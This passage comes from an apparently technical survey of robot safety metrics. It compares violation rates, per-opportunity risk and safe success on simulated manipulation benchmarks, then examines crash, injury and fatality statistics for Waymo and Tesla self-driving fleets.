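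Like these two benchmarks, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) finds that unsafe successes are common. It builds hazards into 66 scenarios in another simulator. In its tests, changes to the layout or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did.

A robot that never touches anything would break no safety rules, but such episodes hardly affect the RoboCasa and LIBERO figures. Fan and colleagues checked all 81 combinations of policy and task set. In 70 of them, the robot touched something in every episode, and in the other 11 it touched nothing in at most 7.2% of episodes.

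### How often and how deep

π0 had the fewest unsafe successes on RoboCasa but the deepest violations. Because safe episodes score 0, the VSI equals the share of episodes that are unsafe times their mean depth. The mean harm of the warehouse robots splits in the same way.

The first version of the paper, which scored four of the nine RoboCasa policies, gives figures for such a split. Its severity scores are lower than those in the later version, so they are useful for comparing π0 with its successor, π0.5, but can't be compared with the other figures here.

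| RoboCasa, first version | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 32.4% | 42.3% |
| Unsafe episodes | 55.4% | 44.3% |
| Mean depth when unsafe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| VSI | 0.197 | 0.113 |

π0's VSI is about 1.7 times that of π0.5. It violated rules 1.25 times as often, and its violations were 1.4 times as deep. Most of this is invisible in the rate of unsafe successes, because 78% of π0's unsafe episodes were failures.

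The difference between the two models may be specific to the kitchen tasks. On LIBERO, in the later version, π0 and π0.5 were unsafe in 22.5% and 22.4% of episodes, with similar mean depths (0.62 and 0.66).

A high mean depth doesn't always mean hard impacts. OpenVLA-7B has a mean depth of 0.77 on LIBERO, compared with 0.60 for GR00T-N1.7. But in about 7% of OpenVLA-7B's episodes the arm touched itself, and each of those episodes automatically scores 1. Together they account for about 0.07 of its VSI of 0.174. An operator whose arm stops harmlessly when it touches itself could reasonably drop that rule, and OpenVLA-7B would then look considerably better.

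### How long violations last

Neither the safety rate nor the VSI accounts for how long a violation lasts. Fan and colleagues measured duration separately, in control steps of 0.05 seconds. For each type of violation, they found the longest run of consecutive violating steps in each episode where it occurred, then reported the median.

| Violation | Typical longest run, LIBERO | Typical longest run, RoboCasa |
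|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 step | 4 steps |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 42 steps | 47 steps |
| Carried object tilted more than 15° | 24 steps | 57 steps |

A per-step rate would give very little weight to hard contacts. On LIBERO, the robot exceeded the force limit in 12.2% of episodes and moved a bystander too far in 9.7% of the episodes where that rule applied. But the median episode with a force violation spent 0.8% of its steps above the limit, while the median episode with a moved bystander spent 31.1% in violation. If every violating episode matched these medians, the per-step rates would be about 0.1% for force and 3% for displacement, a thirtyfold difference between two problems that are about equally common per episode.

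For displacement, more violating steps don't mean more harm. Once the robot pushes a cup 6 millimetres, the cup stays there and every later step counts as a violation, so a push in the first second of an episode gets a higher count than the same push in the last second. Duration does matter for tilt, because a cup that stays tilted for three seconds can spill more than one that tips briefly. For force, the peak is usually more informative than the duration, since a glass can crack in one step.

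A one-step force reading might be an artefact of the simulator, so Fan and colleagues rescored every episode, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps in a row. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa. Even so, the fifteen best LIBERO policies were unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes, and 26% to 46% of successful RoboCasa episodes were unsafe.

### Whether the limits are the right ones

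The 200-newton limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a standard for contact between robots and people. These simulated scenes contain no people, so the number stands in for a limit on damage to furniture and objects. It is probably too strict for a cast-iron pan and far too lenient for a wine glass. Fan and colleagues chose the limits before testing any policy, so they couldn't pick limits to favour a particular policy, but the limits may still be wrong for a given kitchen.

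They therefore recalculated the results from the same episodes with other limits. The default limits are 200 newtons, 5 millimetres and 15 degrees. The last row uses looser limits of 500 newtons, 50 millimetres and 30 degrees, and doubles the limit on joint load.

| Limits | Unsafe share of LIBERO successes | Unsafe share of RoboCasa successes |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
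| Default | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| All limits relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

On RoboCasa, many successes still count as unsafe under even the loosest limits. On LIBERO, this result mostly disappears under those limits, although a bystander limit of 5 centimetres is too loose to distinguish a touch from a shove.

The rankings are less stable than the general finding. With the force limit at 500 newtons, about five in six pairs of policies kept their order on safety, but the safest policy changed in all five sets of tasks (the four LIBERO suites and RoboCasa). Across three safety measures, the top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons, which Fan and colleagues describe as stable under moderate changes. But in 33 of the 90, the new limit changed no policy's score, so the ranking could not have changed. In the other 57, the top policy stayed the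 same 39 times. A buyer choosing the single safest policy should set limits for the objects in their own kitchen before consulting any ranking.

Some tasks cause violations for every policy. On LIBERO-Goal, a suite that includes opening a drawer and putting a bottle in a rack, all 18 policies had safety rates between 59% and 75%, even though they succeeded 94.7% of the time on average. When every policy breaks the same rule on a task, it's hard to know whether they all handle it badly or the task is nearly impossible within the limit. Such tasks lower every policy's safety rate without helping a buyer choose between them.

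Simulated contact forces are also only approximate, so Fan and colleagues ran a small pilot on a real, low-cost arm. They trained a policy, SmolVLA, to pick up four packaged items and put them in a box, and ran it ten times on each item. The arm had no calibrated force sensors. One author checked the videos for two kinds of violation, moved bystanders and slipping or dropped items. Four of the 26 successful episodes (15%) were unsafe. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 34%.

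In all four unsafe successes on the real arm, the item slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box. The simulator had recorded no slips on LIBERO for any of the 18 policies, including SmolVLA. The criteria differ, since the person counted any visible sliding and the simulator required a 2-centimetre drop, and a cheap gripper may hold things badly. Still, the simulated tests never produced the only violation common to all four real cases, so a low simulated violation rate for a rule is weak evidence that a real robot will follow it.

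### Accumulated damage

Another way to score severity is to add up the damage over an episode, much as the navigation benchmarks add up cost. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, gave every object in a simulated home, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. Heat, water and contact forces each reduce it. For contact forces, the damage at each step is:

damage = (damage factor) × (load − threshold), or 0 if the load is below the threshold

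The load is a weighted sum of the forces on the object, with separate weights for impacts and for steady pressure. If an object has several parts, its health score is the lowest score among them. An episode is a safe success if the robot completes the task and every health score stays above 95.

The robot's threshold is 70 and its damage factor is 0.2, so a steady load of 80 on the arm removes 2 points of health per step. After two steps its health is 96, which is still safe. After three it is 94, and after fifty it is 0. The worst-depth score would be the same in all three cases because the load never changes. A wine glass has a threshold of 15 and a factor of 100, so an impact with a load of 16 destroys it in one step. Both contacts would stay far below the 200-newton limit in SafeVLA-Bench.

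Accumulated damage is the more natural measure when harm builds up, as with heat, water or a jammed arm. The two measures differ less for fragile objects, because all the damage happens at the worst moment. The more detailed model requires someone to choose a threshold, two weights and a factor for each object. Balaji and colleagues supply values for the objects in their tasks and present the results as an approximation, not an exact model of each material.

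They tested GR00T, a VLA model from NVIDIA, without training it further on their tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

The paper reports 30 episodes per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which fits 25 episodes better. With either count, one episode changes a percentage by three or four points, far less than the gaps in the top five rows.

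Every success in the last row was safe, but the average health in that task was only 29. Since the safe fifth of episodes must have averaged at least 95, the failed ones averaged about 12. The robot typically did severe damage when it failed, and a metric that counts only unsafe successes would have missed all of it.

π0 did worse than GR00T on the four RoboCasa tasks in this benchmark. It completed 17.5% of episodes and none of them safely, while GR00T completed 73% and did so safely in 18%. In SafeVLA-Bench, by contrast, π0's successes were safe more often than those of GR00T-N1.5 (62% against 44%). The way each benchmark scores damage may explain part of this, but the tasks differ and so may the models' training, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the metric.

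Some evidence suggests that the simulated damage scores track real harm. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all the demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing health scores. They trained another on a larger set, after removing every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. They then ran both policies on a real arm, 20 times each, on two tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf and pouring water near a laptop. The policy trained on the filtered set behaved unsafely, for example by toppling objects or spilling water, in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for the other policy. Their completion rates were similar, at 75% and 70% respectively.

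### Training on the safety labels

Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to improve a policy. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting positions in LIBERO-Spatial, a suite in which the arm picks up a bowl and places it on a plate. Of the 1,600 episodes, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of the successful episodes were unsafe, nearly always because the robot moved an object that wasn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres.

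They then paired safe and unsafe successes that began from the same position, which gave 607 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the safe example in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. Both examples complete the task, so the model learns from the difference in how they do it.

On 200 test episodes with new starting positions, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and unsafe successes fell from 14.5% to 8.2%. The success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. All three runs were safer than the original model, but their safety rates varied widely, at 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. Training the model on a random half of its safe successes, without unsafe ones for comparison, raised safety only to 86.0%.

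The same rules produced the training labels and the test scores, so the gain shows that the model learned to follow these rules, but not necessarily that it became gentler in general. In this suite, π0.5 exceeded the force limit in only about 1% of episodes before training. On RoboCasa it exceeded the limit in a third of episodes, and nobody has yet tested whether the same training would reduce those harder contacts.

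## Counting violations per opportunity instead of per episode

A violation rate counts a stalled robot arm as safe, so a developer can lower the rate by making the robot do less, even if it handles objects no more carefully.

In an experiment that shows the problem, Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of a GR00T model doing kitchen tasks. In a short version, they told the model to move slowly and to stop rather than force the task. A long version also listed eight kinds of hazard.

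| Prompt | Successful episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Short safety prompt | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Long safety prompt | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long prompt eliminated about five in six successes but only about one in eleven unsafe episodes. Judging by the last column alone, the prompt made the robot slightly safer. But a robot that gets so much less done probably also has fewer chances to break a rule, which could explain the whole improvement. (Elsewhere the paper gives 54.7% success and 35.5% violations for the same training setup, so these figures are comparable only with each other.)

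### Triggered events

To tell care from inaction, a tester can count the chances. Huang and colleagues check 20 rules in eight categories, including stable grasps, safe releases and keeping raw food away from clean dishes. Most of the rules apply only after something specific happens. The rule that a released object must come to rest applies once a grasp ends, and the rule against reaching into a half-open drawer applies when the gripper goes in. Each such moment is a triggered event. If a rule has N triggered events and V violations, then:

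risk per trigger = V ÷ N

A program called a monitor follows each rule through the episode in steps of 0.05 seconds. A simple monitor would stop at the first violation, because a rule of the form "always do X" is then broken for good. Here, each rule comes with a second formula that describes recovery. After a violation, the monitor times how long the robot stays in the unsafe state, waits for the recovery, and then re-arms, which means that it starts checking the rule afresh. This gives a second measure:

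time in violation per trigger = (steps in violation) ÷ N

Take the rule that a held object must stay firmly in the gripper, and suppose a robot is carrying a bottle:

1. At least two parts of the gripper touch the bottle and the fingers are closed. After five such steps in a row, the monitor registers a grasp, and N goes up by one.
2. At every step, the monitor works out where the bottle should be if it moved rigidly with the gripper. The grasp counts as stable if the real position is within 3 centimetres of this and the real angle within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees).
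3. At step 80, the bottle slips 4 centimetres. V goes up by one, and the monitor starts timing.
4. At step 81, the bottle falls out. The grasp is over, so the monitor records one step in violation and re-arms for the next grasp.

If the robot then picks the bottle up safely three more times, the episode has four triggers and one violation, a risk per trigger of 25%. An episode violation rate would only record that the episode was unsafe. If the episode had ended while the robot was still holding the bottle steadily, the monitor would not have counted a violation, since holding on is not dangerous.

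A separate rule checks how each grasp ends. The gripper must be opening or the bottle must already be resting on something; otherwise, the monitor counts an accidental drop. The fall at step 81 breaks this rule too, so one mishap adds two violations. The first rule compares the bottle's position afresh at every step, so it misses any slip slower than 3 centimetres per step. A bottle that slides gradually through the fingers breaks no rule until it falls, when the second rule catches it.

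The count also depends on when one violation ends and the next begins. *Alpha* (2026), a test that injects faults into a robot arm controlled by a language model, logged 124 violation readings in one condition, all from two incidents that lasted 602 simulation steps in total. The tester can choose how long a gap must be to separate two incidents, but here any choice from 1 to 60 steps gave the same count because the contact never broke off. The choice would matter much more if the contact were intermittent.

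A risk per trigger means little if the robot triggered almost nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage:

coverage = (rules the robot triggered) ÷ (rules that human demonstrations of the task trigger)

A robot that stalls after its first grasp has low coverage, so its risk figure describes only a small part of the task. Six of the 20 rules never trigger in LIBERO, whose scenes contain no raw food or taps. A table of rules kept and broken would show those six as perfect, but they add nothing to V or N when risk is calculated per trigger.

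### Longer tasks and different hazards

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO's 40 tasks and five of them on 50 RoboCasa-365 tasks. Every policy ran 50 episodes of each task.

On RoboCasa, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 12% on "atomic" tasks, which need a single skill, to 60% on the longest ones. Longer tasks contain more grasps, placements and doors, so some increase is likely even if the robot is equally reliable at each. But the risk per trigger (each opportunity to break a rule) also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075. Individual violations took up a smaller share of the longer episodes, so they weren't simply lasting longer. LIBERO has no tasks of comparable length, and its rate of unsafe episodes stayed below 11%.

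Which hazard is most serious depends on whether you count total violations or violations per trigger. Collisions and other unwanted contact account for the most violations in total, but they also had 8.3 to 18.8 triggers in a typical RoboCasa episode, depending on the policy, compared with 1.5 to 2.2 for releasing an object. Per trigger, the two categories are about equally risky. An engineer who wants to prevent as many violations as possible should still start with collisions.

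Contamination ranks first by time in violation. Its risk per trigger is 1.15 to 1.96. This ratio isn't a probability and can exceed 1, because a gripper that touches raw meat once may then touch several clean things. The simulator has no way to wash the gripper, so the robot stays contaminated until the episode ends. In many tasks, raw food is also touching boards and plates from the start. For these reasons, Huang and colleagues treat the contamination figures as a feature of the tasks rather than a fault of the policies.

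The collision figures count contact as a violation only if it lasts more than 20 steps (one second), regardless of its force. They therefore miss a hard knock that lasts half a second, which a force limit like the one in SafeVLA-Bench would catch.

### Whether the ranking changes

On both benchmarks, Huang and colleagues got the same order of policies from the per-episode rate as from the risk per trigger. The per-episode rate in their chart is the share of rule checks that failed, where one check is one rule in one episode. They conclude that counting triggers changes what is measured but not how the policies rank. A buyer who only wants to know which policy is safest would therefore get the same answer from either measure.

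The paper also examines whether more capable policies are safer. On LIBERO they clearly are, with a correlation of −0.99 between success rate and risk per trigger. On RoboCasa the correlation is +0.66, and the paper concludes that the most capable policies can be the least safe. But this conclusion rests on only five policies, and the correlation is not statistically significant. If success and risk were unrelated, five policies would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, more than a fifth of the time.

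Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. Huang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 after three kinds of training, which raised its success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%. Its risk per trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, and the error bars overlapped for every pair. The more capable versions here were about as safe at each opportunity as the less capable ones.

The ranking probably held partly because few of these robots stood idle. All of the policies were tested on the benchmark they had trained on, and Fan and colleagues had found that robots on LIBERO and RoboCasa almost always touch something. The choice of denominator should matter more when only some policies act.

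### Robots that never touch anything

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested such a mixture. Their benchmark has 200 household tasks, such as closing a jar before lifting it or taking a cup from a crowded table without knocking anything over. An episode counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The violation rate then splits in two:

violation rate = (share of episodes engaged) × (violation rate among engaged episodes)

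They ran three models off the shelf, then trained those three and a fourth on safe demonstrations of the tasks. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged episodes | Violations among all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, off the shelf | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| SmolVLA, off the shelf | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| π0.5, trained | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
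| π0.5, off the shelf | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0, trained | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| GR00T N1.6, trained | 87.0% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| SmolVLA, trained | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

In the last column, the two safest policies are off-the-shelf models that completed almost none of their tasks. SmolVLA comes second mainly because it touched nothing in two thirds of its episodes. Among engaged episodes only, it drops to sixth and the trained π0.5 rises from third to first. But the four trained policies, which were all active in more than 80% of episodes, keep the same order on both measures, as the policies did in the study by Huang and colleagues.

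The split also explains why training seemed to make two models less safe. π0's overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it engaged in far more episodes, even though its violation rate among engaged episodes fell slightly.

Counting only engaged episodes can distort comparisons between policies, because robots may engage more often on some tasks than on others. No policy ever broke a rule on the crowded-table tasks, which make up 165 of the 600 episodes. Off-the-shelf π0 touched something in 143 of those 165 but in only 195 of the other 435, so crowded-table episodes make up a large part of its engaged episodes. Without them, its violation rate among engaged episodes rises from 29.6% to 51%, and it falls behind the trained GR00T, at 46%. A fair comparison needs separate figures for each type of task, or the same mix of tasks for every policy.

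Engagement is also a coarse measure of opportunity. A robot counts as engaged whether it brushes against a jar and then stops, or closes the jar and carries it across the table.

### Safe success

A simpler way to avoid rewarding inaction is to count only the episodes that went entirely right:

safe success rate = (episodes that complete the task with no violation) ÷ (all episodes)

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of episodes completed safely as its main metric, so a robot that freezes scores zero. Each of the paper's 97 tasks contains a hazard that makes the obvious way to finish unsafe, but a safe way exists. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle, and it should move the bottle first. The four policies tested completed 33.7% of episodes on average but only 9.8% safely, so about 71% of the successes broke a safety rule.

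GR00T N1.7, one of the four, shows why Luo and colleagues warn against reading a violation rate alone. On tasks where the danger lies in how the robot leaves things at the end, it had the lowest violation rate, 39% against an average of 52%. But it also had the lowest success rate over the whole benchmark (10.6%) and the lowest safe success rate (2.2%). Its violation rate on those tasks may have been low because it seldom got as far as putting anything down.

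Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that described the specific hazard, such as the bottle on the can. These prompts mainly made the robots finish fewer tasks, whether safely or not. Success fell from 33.7% to 22.0%, with unsafe successes falling from 23.9% to 16.1% and safe successes from 9.8% to 5.9%. The overall violation rate rose slightly, from 69.7% to 71.6%.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a way of choosing safer robot actions, also defines safe success as a completed task with no violations. *NOMOS* (2026) applies the idea to software agents. It describes a gate that blocks any tool call that would break a written company policy. A gate that blocked everything would prevent every violation, so the paper also reports how many tasks the agent completes without a violation. On the retail tasks, the gate did not lower that number.

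Safe success counts a failure the same way whether the robot did nothing or broke the crockery, so an operator who pays for damage still needs the violation rate.

Safe success in simulation may carry over to real robots better than violation rates do. Peng and colleagues ran three trained policies on a real arm and in matching simulated scenes, in twelve combinations of policy, task and condition. Simulated and real safe success rates had a correlation of 0.88, though much of this probably reflects task success, which had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. On the crowded table, with the target object recoloured or the objects moved, π0.5 broke a rule in 17 of 30 real episodes but in none of the 30 simulated ones.

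### Robots that create their own opportunities

Dividing by opportunities can also make a robot look safer than it is if it needlessly creates dangerous situations. Suppose one robot picks up a glass once per episode and drops it 5% of the time. Another needs five grasps per episode and drops the glass on 3% of them. The second robot has a lower risk per grasp, but it drops 15 glasses per 100 episodes, compared with 5 for the first.

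This worry is realistic because clumsy robots do generate extra triggers. Huang and colleagues compared successful and failed episodes on tasks of similar complexity. The failed episodes had more triggered events but involved fewer distinct rules, because the robot kept retrying, regrasping and bumping into things without making progress. Policies with more triggers per episode also had lower success rates.

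In their data, failed episodes had extra triggers, but their risk per trigger was still 1.7 to 7 times that of successful ones. The per-trigger figure does miss a real improvement in the comparison of GR00T's training methods. From the least to the most capable version, triggers fell by 26% and violations fell by about as much, so the ratio hardly changed. In a real kitchen, a quarter fewer violations would matter, whether the robot achieved it by moving more steadily or by making fewer unnecessary grasps.

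The reply to the objection is to report both figures, which Huang and colleagues do. They are linked by the number of triggers:

violations per episode = (triggers per episode) × (risk per trigger)

If the first factor falls across versions of a robot doing the same task while coverage stays steady, this suggests the robot is wasting fewer movements. If coverage falls as well, the robot is probably doing less of the job. A fall in the second factor means the robot handles each situation more reliably. Another option would be to divide the robot's violations by the number of triggers in a human demonstration of the same task, a number the robot could not change by fumbling.

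An owner who pays for breakages should look first at violations per episode and safe success, since a dropped glass costs the same however many times the robot picked it up. Risk per trigger is more useful for predicting the robot's performance in a different job, where it may handle glasses ten times as often, but the prediction is less accurate the more the jobs differ. An operator who measured a risk of 0.03 on short RoboCasa tasks and applied it to every opportunity in a long task would predict fewer than half of the violations that actually occur.

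## Self-driving cars: crashes per mile, injuries and deaths

Self-driving cars have a longer public safety record than any other robot that works among people, with exposure nearly always measured in miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and publishes its crash counts for those miles. Most people accept miles as the denominator, so they argue mainly about which events to count.

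### From disengagements to deaths

The oldest public measure is the disengagement, when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California made companies that tested on its roads report disengagements every year. A company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in, or by testing on quiet suburban streets, but neither makes the car safer. The measure also stops working once there is no driver in the car.

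A takeover is more informative if engineers work out what would have happened without it. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) describe developers doing this after each incident. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators and counts both real and simulated collisions.

Crash counts avoid the guesswork, but companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, that included almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. About half of all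 crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

The difference in rules is large enough to reverse the comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind that statement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. After they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads, 372 driverless Waymo crashes remained over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's crash rate looks about 80% higher.

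Teoh and colleagues then read each company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of the 372 incidents. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

The judgement of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Waymo would match the human rate with about 203 reportable crashes, so Teoh and colleagues would need to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they left out.

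Changes in reporting rules can also affect a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents per million miles for self-driving cars in the US fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven grew by a factor of about 3.3. The total number of incidents therefore nearly doubled, and the total matters more than the rate to a city's ambulance service. Part of the fall in the rate may be due to the damage thresholds that NHTSA introduced for these reports in June 2025.

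More severe outcomes are easier to compare because fewer of them go unreported. The first two rows of the table come from Teoh and colleagues and cover 2021 to 2024. The other rows come from Waymo and cover all its driverless miles through June 2026. The approximate counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Event | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes |
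|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash | 7.4 | no comparable figure | – | 372 |
| Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 64 |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 |

The airbag row is the least open to dispute, because an airbag either fires or it doesn't. But a car can hit a pedestrian without setting off any airbag. The injury row includes pedestrians, though it counts a sore neck the same as a broken spine. The last row is closest to what most people mean by safety, but it is based on about three crashes.

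### What a clean record proves

The rarer the event, the more miles it takes to say anything about it. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single failure, and p is its chance of failing on any one mile. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for a small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). To find a 95% upper bound on p, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

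If the true rate were any higher than 3/n, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to ask how many miles a fleet would need. US traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

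A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving. At the human rates in the RAND report, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

These distances are best cases because they assume no deaths. With one death, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. With two deaths, the distance is about 578 million miles. Measuring the death rate itself takes much longer. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their hundred cars.

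*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates in the billions of miles use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula.

The required mileage depends on whether deaths or crashes are counted. The website Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people for reasons that have little to do with the driving. The site gives 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. Counting crashes instead would lower the human rate by about 8% and raise the requirement to about 300 million miles.

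A fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, whereas a national crash count records a collision between two human drivers once. A fleet's crash rate should therefore be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, rather than the number of crashes. Waymo calculates that US drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than that.

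### What Waymo's miles can settle

Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone.

At the human rate from the IIHS study, drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't say how many, if any, of its three or so crashes with "serious injury or worse" were fatal. If two were, the result would fall just short of the usual 95% standard, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study included no deaths, but a fleet at the human rate would have had a one in three chance of having none.

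Even with so few serious-injury crashes, the data clearly show that Waymo's rate is below its human benchmark, because the benchmark predicts about 58 such crashes. The upper end of a 95% range around Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The injury and airbag figures are based on many more crashes.

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own staff. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. A 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction in injury crashes has changed little since the 2024 paper and is now 82%, over nearly forty times the distance.

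### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla provides much less data. In July 2026 its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that is accurate, zero incidents over that distance only rules out rates above 3 ÷ 380,000, or about 7.9 per million miles. A fleet with the same rate of police-reportable crashes as the human drivers in the IIHS study would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without one. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

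*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, November 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the eight happened in driverless service, with the Cybercabs moving at about 8 kilometres per hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Calculating a crash rate would also require the mileage over which the eight crashes occurred.

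*Where ADS Crashes Differ* does without the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, given that a crash happened. This works for every company that files reports. It can show, for instance, that an unusually large share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its cars crash too often.

Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that requires a person to watch the road. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the commentator Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes with this system and with the robotaxis have both grown faster than the miles driven. City driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of the assisted miles in Tesla's reports. That shift probably explains little of the increase, since airbag crashes rose almost as fast on highways (160%) as elsewhere (186%). None of this is much evidence of how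 the robotaxis drive without a supervisor.

### Objections on benchmarks, roads and fault

The human benchmark is less certain than Waymo's own rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and includes only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure.

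Across all cities, Waymo's injury rate is 82% below Waymo's own benchmark and 55% below the IIHS one. Both comparisons show a benefit, but its size is much less certain. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is its estimate of injury crashes avoided, which assumes at least one injured person per crash. With the IIHS benchmark, it would be about 220.

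A second objection is that average human driving is a poor standard. Streetsblog's (2026) headline on the IIHS findings called the human bar far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs.

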